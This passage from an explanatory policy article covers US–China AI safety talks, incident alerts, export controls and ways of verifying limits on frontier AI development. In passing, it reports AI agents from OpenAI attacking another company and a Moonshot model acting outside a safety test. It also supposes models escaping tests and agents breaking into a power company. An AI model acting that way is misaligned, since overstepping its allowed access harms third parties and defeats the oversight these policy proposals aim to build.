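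It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning declined to give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date by 17 November. Two days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and human control of AI, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have met separately, but neither government appears to have said so by early December.

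The incident channel is just as vague. EconoTimes found nothing public about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. If an official in Beijing learned today that a Chinese model had escaped from a test, the official would find no published rule on whether the case was serious enough to report or whom to call. The governments may have settled these points privately. If they haven't, officials could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about procedure.

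### Fear that the other side will cheat

The United States and China each worry about holding back while the other secretly races ahead. In the table below, each country either limits its most dangerous AI development or races. The first number in each pair is an invented score for how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second is the same for China.

| | China holds back | China races |
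|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing, whether or not China races. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each side would gain by breaking it.

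Now suppose each side has a 50% chance of detecting the other's secret race early enough to start racing too. A country that cheats gets 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5. The other country averages 0.5.

| | China holds back | China races secretly |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **US races secretly** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Cheating on a country that holds back now yields an average of 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back too. If the chance of detection is d, cheating yields an average of 4 − 3d, so holding back is better when d is above one-third. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Verification can therefore keep an agreement going, but it doesn't give two governments that distrust each other enough reason to start one.

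How likely detection must be depends on how much a government expects to gain by winning. Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (German Marshall Fund, *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, 2026). If a government values racing alone at 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection has to be above 78%. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that careless development mostly hurts the country that allows it. If that makes racing alone worth only 2, a government that thinks its rival will probably hold back should hold back too, even without verification. So two governments can disagree about how much verification they need because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

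False alarms are another obstacle. If inspections had a 10% chance each year of producing a false accusation against a country, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 41%. An agreement needs a way to investigate an accusation before the accuser speeds up its own AI development in response.

### Trade and military secrets

An inspector who can confirm that a company is keeping its promises can often also learn how it builds its models. The US and Chinese governments already accuse each other of acting unfairly. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. China called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok.

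This dispute makes joint testing harder. To test a model thoroughly, a foreign institute has to send it thousands of questions and keep the answers, as someone distilling it would. The American company would have to trust the institute not to pass the answers on.

One side's reason for holding talks can make the other side cautious. Former US officials told the South China Morning Post that AI talks with China give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The Chinese delegation therefore has a good reason to say little in those talks.

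Cooperation on military AI is even harder. The World Internet Conference left it out of its report on frontier AI, although it acknowledged that military AI is an important part of AI safety. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot one month and a military model the next, so if an agreement covered only civilian work, a government could move a forbidden project to an army data centre. Few armed forces would let a rival inspect one.

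### Export controls

The United States and its partners bar China from buying the most advanced AI chips. Amodei wants to keep these restrictions and get China's help in slowing AI development worldwide. These aims are compatible from an American point of view, because a larger lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind. But they look to Beijing like a request to help preserve that lead. China's Foreign Ministry responded to his September essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

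Export controls on chips may also make an agreement harder to check. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators widely expect further restrictions to push China towards self-sufficiency. Inspectors could use foreign sellers' export records to estimate how many chips a country has, but they would have no such records for chips that China makes for itself.

In principle, the United States could offer China chips in exchange for inspections. China wants the chips, and inspectors would know where they were. But if the deal failed, China would keep the chips and could end the inspections. The United States would therefore want to release the chips in small batches, and China would want an assurance that the next batch would come.

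### Different legal definitions

Reporting rules and definitions of an AI incident differ across jurisdictions and international bodies. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the theft, but California would not require a report. Under the OECD's definitions, the theft would probably be a hazard rather than an incident. The World Internet Conference counts an event as an incident only if it causes consequences such as injury or property loss, so its classification would depend on whether stolen weights count as lost property. It is unclear whether the theft would justify an alert between Washington and Beijing.

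Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that the EU has no direct counterpart to California's terms "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". This complicates cooperation even between friendly governments. If the EU's AI Office compared its count of serious incidents with California's, the two totals would cover different kinds of events.

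The governments could solve this without changing their domestic laws by agreeing on a short list of events that always justify a warning. Gomez and colleagues propose this for stolen weights and loss of control.

### Countries that can't test or collect reports

Two surveys published in 2026 show that few countries could contribute much to a shared system. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries using 22 indicators in six areas. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on safety testing, verification and compliance, and accountability.

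Fewer than 30% of the countries surveyed, seven at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for incident reporting. The share was also below 30% for controls on what a deployed system may do, and for safeguards for data, supply chains and open-source software. The survey found clear gaps in emergency response, in reviews after an incident, and in exchanging information and holding exercises across borders.

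Because the assessment relies on public information, it could give a low score to a country with a good but confidential reporting system and a high score to one that publishes a rule but ignores it. The 24 countries are not a random sample, and the conference says its results are not a ranking. Several large Chinese companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, contributed to the report, as did foreign organisations such as the British Standards Institution.

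The conference proposes coordinated tests, checks on safety commitments and joint responses to incidents. It also calls for better arrangements for agents and open models, so that officials can trace who is responsible for a problem. Finally, it proposes that countries share testing tools, methods and case studies with those that lack them. This sharing is the most practical place to begin, because a country without evaluators can do little with another country's test results.

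Schwab and colleagues studied 20 "middle powers", counting the EU as one, which they define as places that matter to AI regulation but host no frontier developer. None of them can therefore control a model where it is made. France and Canada are borderline cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models but fall below the frontier on estimated computing power. The team read laws, guidance, strategies and proposals, and recorded each provision separately in four areas: risk assessment, testing and verification, prohibitions, and incident reporting. They also recorded when they could confirm that a provision did not exist. Experts helped check the findings for each jurisdiction.

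The main finding is that most middle powers have written something in each area but have made little of it compulsory.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
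| Jurisdictions outside the EU that legally require model developers to run tests | None |

Schwab and colleagues also found gaps in incident reporting across these jurisdictions: no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate an incident because its harm would be irreversible. The reporting duties that do exist come mostly from other areas of law, and they fall on companies that use or sell AI products, not on those that build the models. A bank might have to tell its regulator that an AI system had failed, while the foreign company that built the model would not have to report anything to that regulator.

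Unlike the conference's survey, the study records when a rule is absent, so readers can't mistake a missing rule for one that nobody looked for. But the study is a working paper, and it covers what governments have written down, not whether they enforce it.

Both surveys suggest that a warning from Washington or Beijing would often reach officials who couldn't check it. Almost every testing body that Schwab and colleagues identified also lacks the power to act on its results.

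### Domestic politics

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI regulation and warned that rules could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, after agreeing to the alert system, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who has told voters that regulation would let China win can agree to a hotline without contradicting himself, but would find it much harder to defend a joint limit on AI development.

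Chinese commentary creates a similar problem. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Trump had sought the talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. If the talks are a sign of American weakness, a Chinese concession on AI looks unnecessary.

Other issues also offer politicians quicker rewards than AI. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says the United States and China might start with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chip controls. A farm deal could also help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' midterm losses.

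Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a trade dispute could end it, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A dispute over Taiwan could too. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. A channel for emergencies should keep working when relations are bad, so the two governments would be wise to separate it from the trade talks.

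China and the United States are also each building their own group of partners. In July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South. In November, the United States and nine other countries reportedly signed a declaration on AI, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that nobody should form "closed, exclusive small circles" (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)). If each group adopts its own tests and reporting forms, somebody will later have to reconcile them.

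### Open-weight models

A shared limit on open-weight models would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies are trying to spread affordable open models around the world, while most American frontier models are closed. The United States may be moving in the same direction as China. Bessent said in September that it needs more open models to counter China, according to ABC News. Both governments will find it harder to restrict open models as they increasingly treat them as a way to win influence.

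An alert also helps less once people have downloaded a model. If a Chinese developer discovered that its open model could help people make a pathogen, a prompt warning would let other governments alert laboratories and companies that sell DNA, but it would not remove the danger.

Open models have one advantage for verification, which is that American testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model without visiting China or asking permission. They can check what the model does, but they can't tell how its developer trained it or whether the developer has a stronger one in private.

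### How each side could check the other

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a joint paper on verification by Chinese and Western researchers, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. The researchers first ask how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague, but inspectors could investigate the claim that "No company here will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model next year".

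Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider them complementary. The examples in the table show why a government might want all three.

| Approach | A possible use | What it could confirm | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors read records, interview staff and watch tests | The developer ran the tests it reported | Work at a site that nobody declared |
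| Proof | The developer shows mathematically that two copies of a model are identical, without revealing either | The model in use is the one that testers examined | A second, secret model |
| Infrastructure | Inspectors count chips and measure electricity use | A site is too small for a forbidden training run | Better algorithms, and hidden sites |

To prove that the model in use is the one inspectors tested, a developer could use a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the model's weights. If anybody changes the weights, the code changes too. The developer gives inspectors the code when they test the model, and months later a trusted device calculates it again from the model in use. If the codes match, the weights are the same. The inspectors never see the weights, which protects the company's secrets. But they have to trust the device, and a match doesn't show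 how good the tests were.

Inspectors can rule out some violations of a limit on training runs by counting chips. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 40% of that in practice. Reaching the limit would take 100,000 chips about 289 days and 10,000 chips nearly eight years. An inspector who finds 10,000 chips at a site with no fast connection to any other can be confident that the site won't break the limit within a year. The site could still be dangerous, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with fewer operations.

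Shih and colleagues say the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust, because a monitoring device built by one country could contain a hidden way to spy on the other. If engineers from both countries designed the device together and either side could take samples apart, it would be much harder to hide anything in it.

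Arms control offers both an encouraging and a discouraging example. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. They checked shipments large enough to contain a banned missile and did not need to know everything that happened inside the plants. The countries did not trust each other, but each allowed inspections because it wanted to inspect the other.

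The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Biological work is easy to hide because it can take place in ordinary-looking laboratories. AI falls somewhere in between, because a large data centre uses enough electricity to be noticed but a finished model fits on a portable drive. Governments could therefore verify limits on large training runs more easily than limits on who has a copy of a model.

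### What is possible without trust

Two governments that distrust each other can still cooperate when each gains something even if the other does little, and incident alerts are the best example. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system does not need strategic trust, only for China and the United States to admit that both are vulnerable. That should be getting easier, because the incidents made public in 2026 were not all American. Most involved American companies, but Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund.

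Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese electricity company during a test. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American addresses and may suspect an attack by the US government. A useful alert would include when the agents got in, which addresses they used, whether they were still active and how to block them. It wouldn't need to include anything about how the model works. The United States would have a selfish reason to send the alert, because it wouldn't want China to retaliate for an accident.

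EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misunderstanding in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. LaRoche pointed to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model, but noted that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for sending an alert or common understanding of how to respond.

The country receiving the alert might not believe it, however, because a government that had really attacked the electricity company could also blame a runaway agent. The sender would need evidence, such as logs that show the test going wrong, and that evidence would be more convincing if an independent investigator had examined it. The two countries could agree now on which logs a developer must keep for this purpose.

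A government also can't warn anyone about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover that its agents had attacked another company, and California's law would not have required a report even then. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies noted that the planned system does not involve private companies. How quickly governments can warn each other depends on how quickly companies report incidents, so a channel between them needs domestic reporting rules on both sides. The channel should also accept questions from victims, so that Chinese officials who noticed an intrusion first could ask whether an American developer recognised it.

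The history of direct lines between the United States and China is discouraging. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A treaty can't make officials answer a call, but routine use might help. If technical staff exchanged a test message every week and ran a joint exercise twice a year, they would know whom to call, and a missed message would be a sign that something might be wrong.

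The two countries could also exchange technical information. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could slow even this. For example, the countries could compare how they check that a test environment has no internet connection, since neither would lose an advantage if the other's agents stopped escaping.

Other countries don't have to wait for the two powers. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws before they agree on which AI abilities to prohibit. Any country could name an office to receive incident reports and give its testing body the power to act. Researchers disagree about how much such rules influence developers abroad. Some think a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market. Others reply that the EU's Code of Practice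 requires safeguards in the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If they are right, the EU can improve safety even in countries that haven't signed any agreement.

The United Nations is the broadest forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. The panel summarises evidence without telling governments what to do, and neither body covers military AI. China says that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, and that it will also keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Trump's opposition to global rules makes a binding UN agreement unlikely while he is in office. The panel's summaries are still useful to countries without their own evaluators, but the panel can't inspect developers, so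 it depends on what companies and governments are willing to show it.
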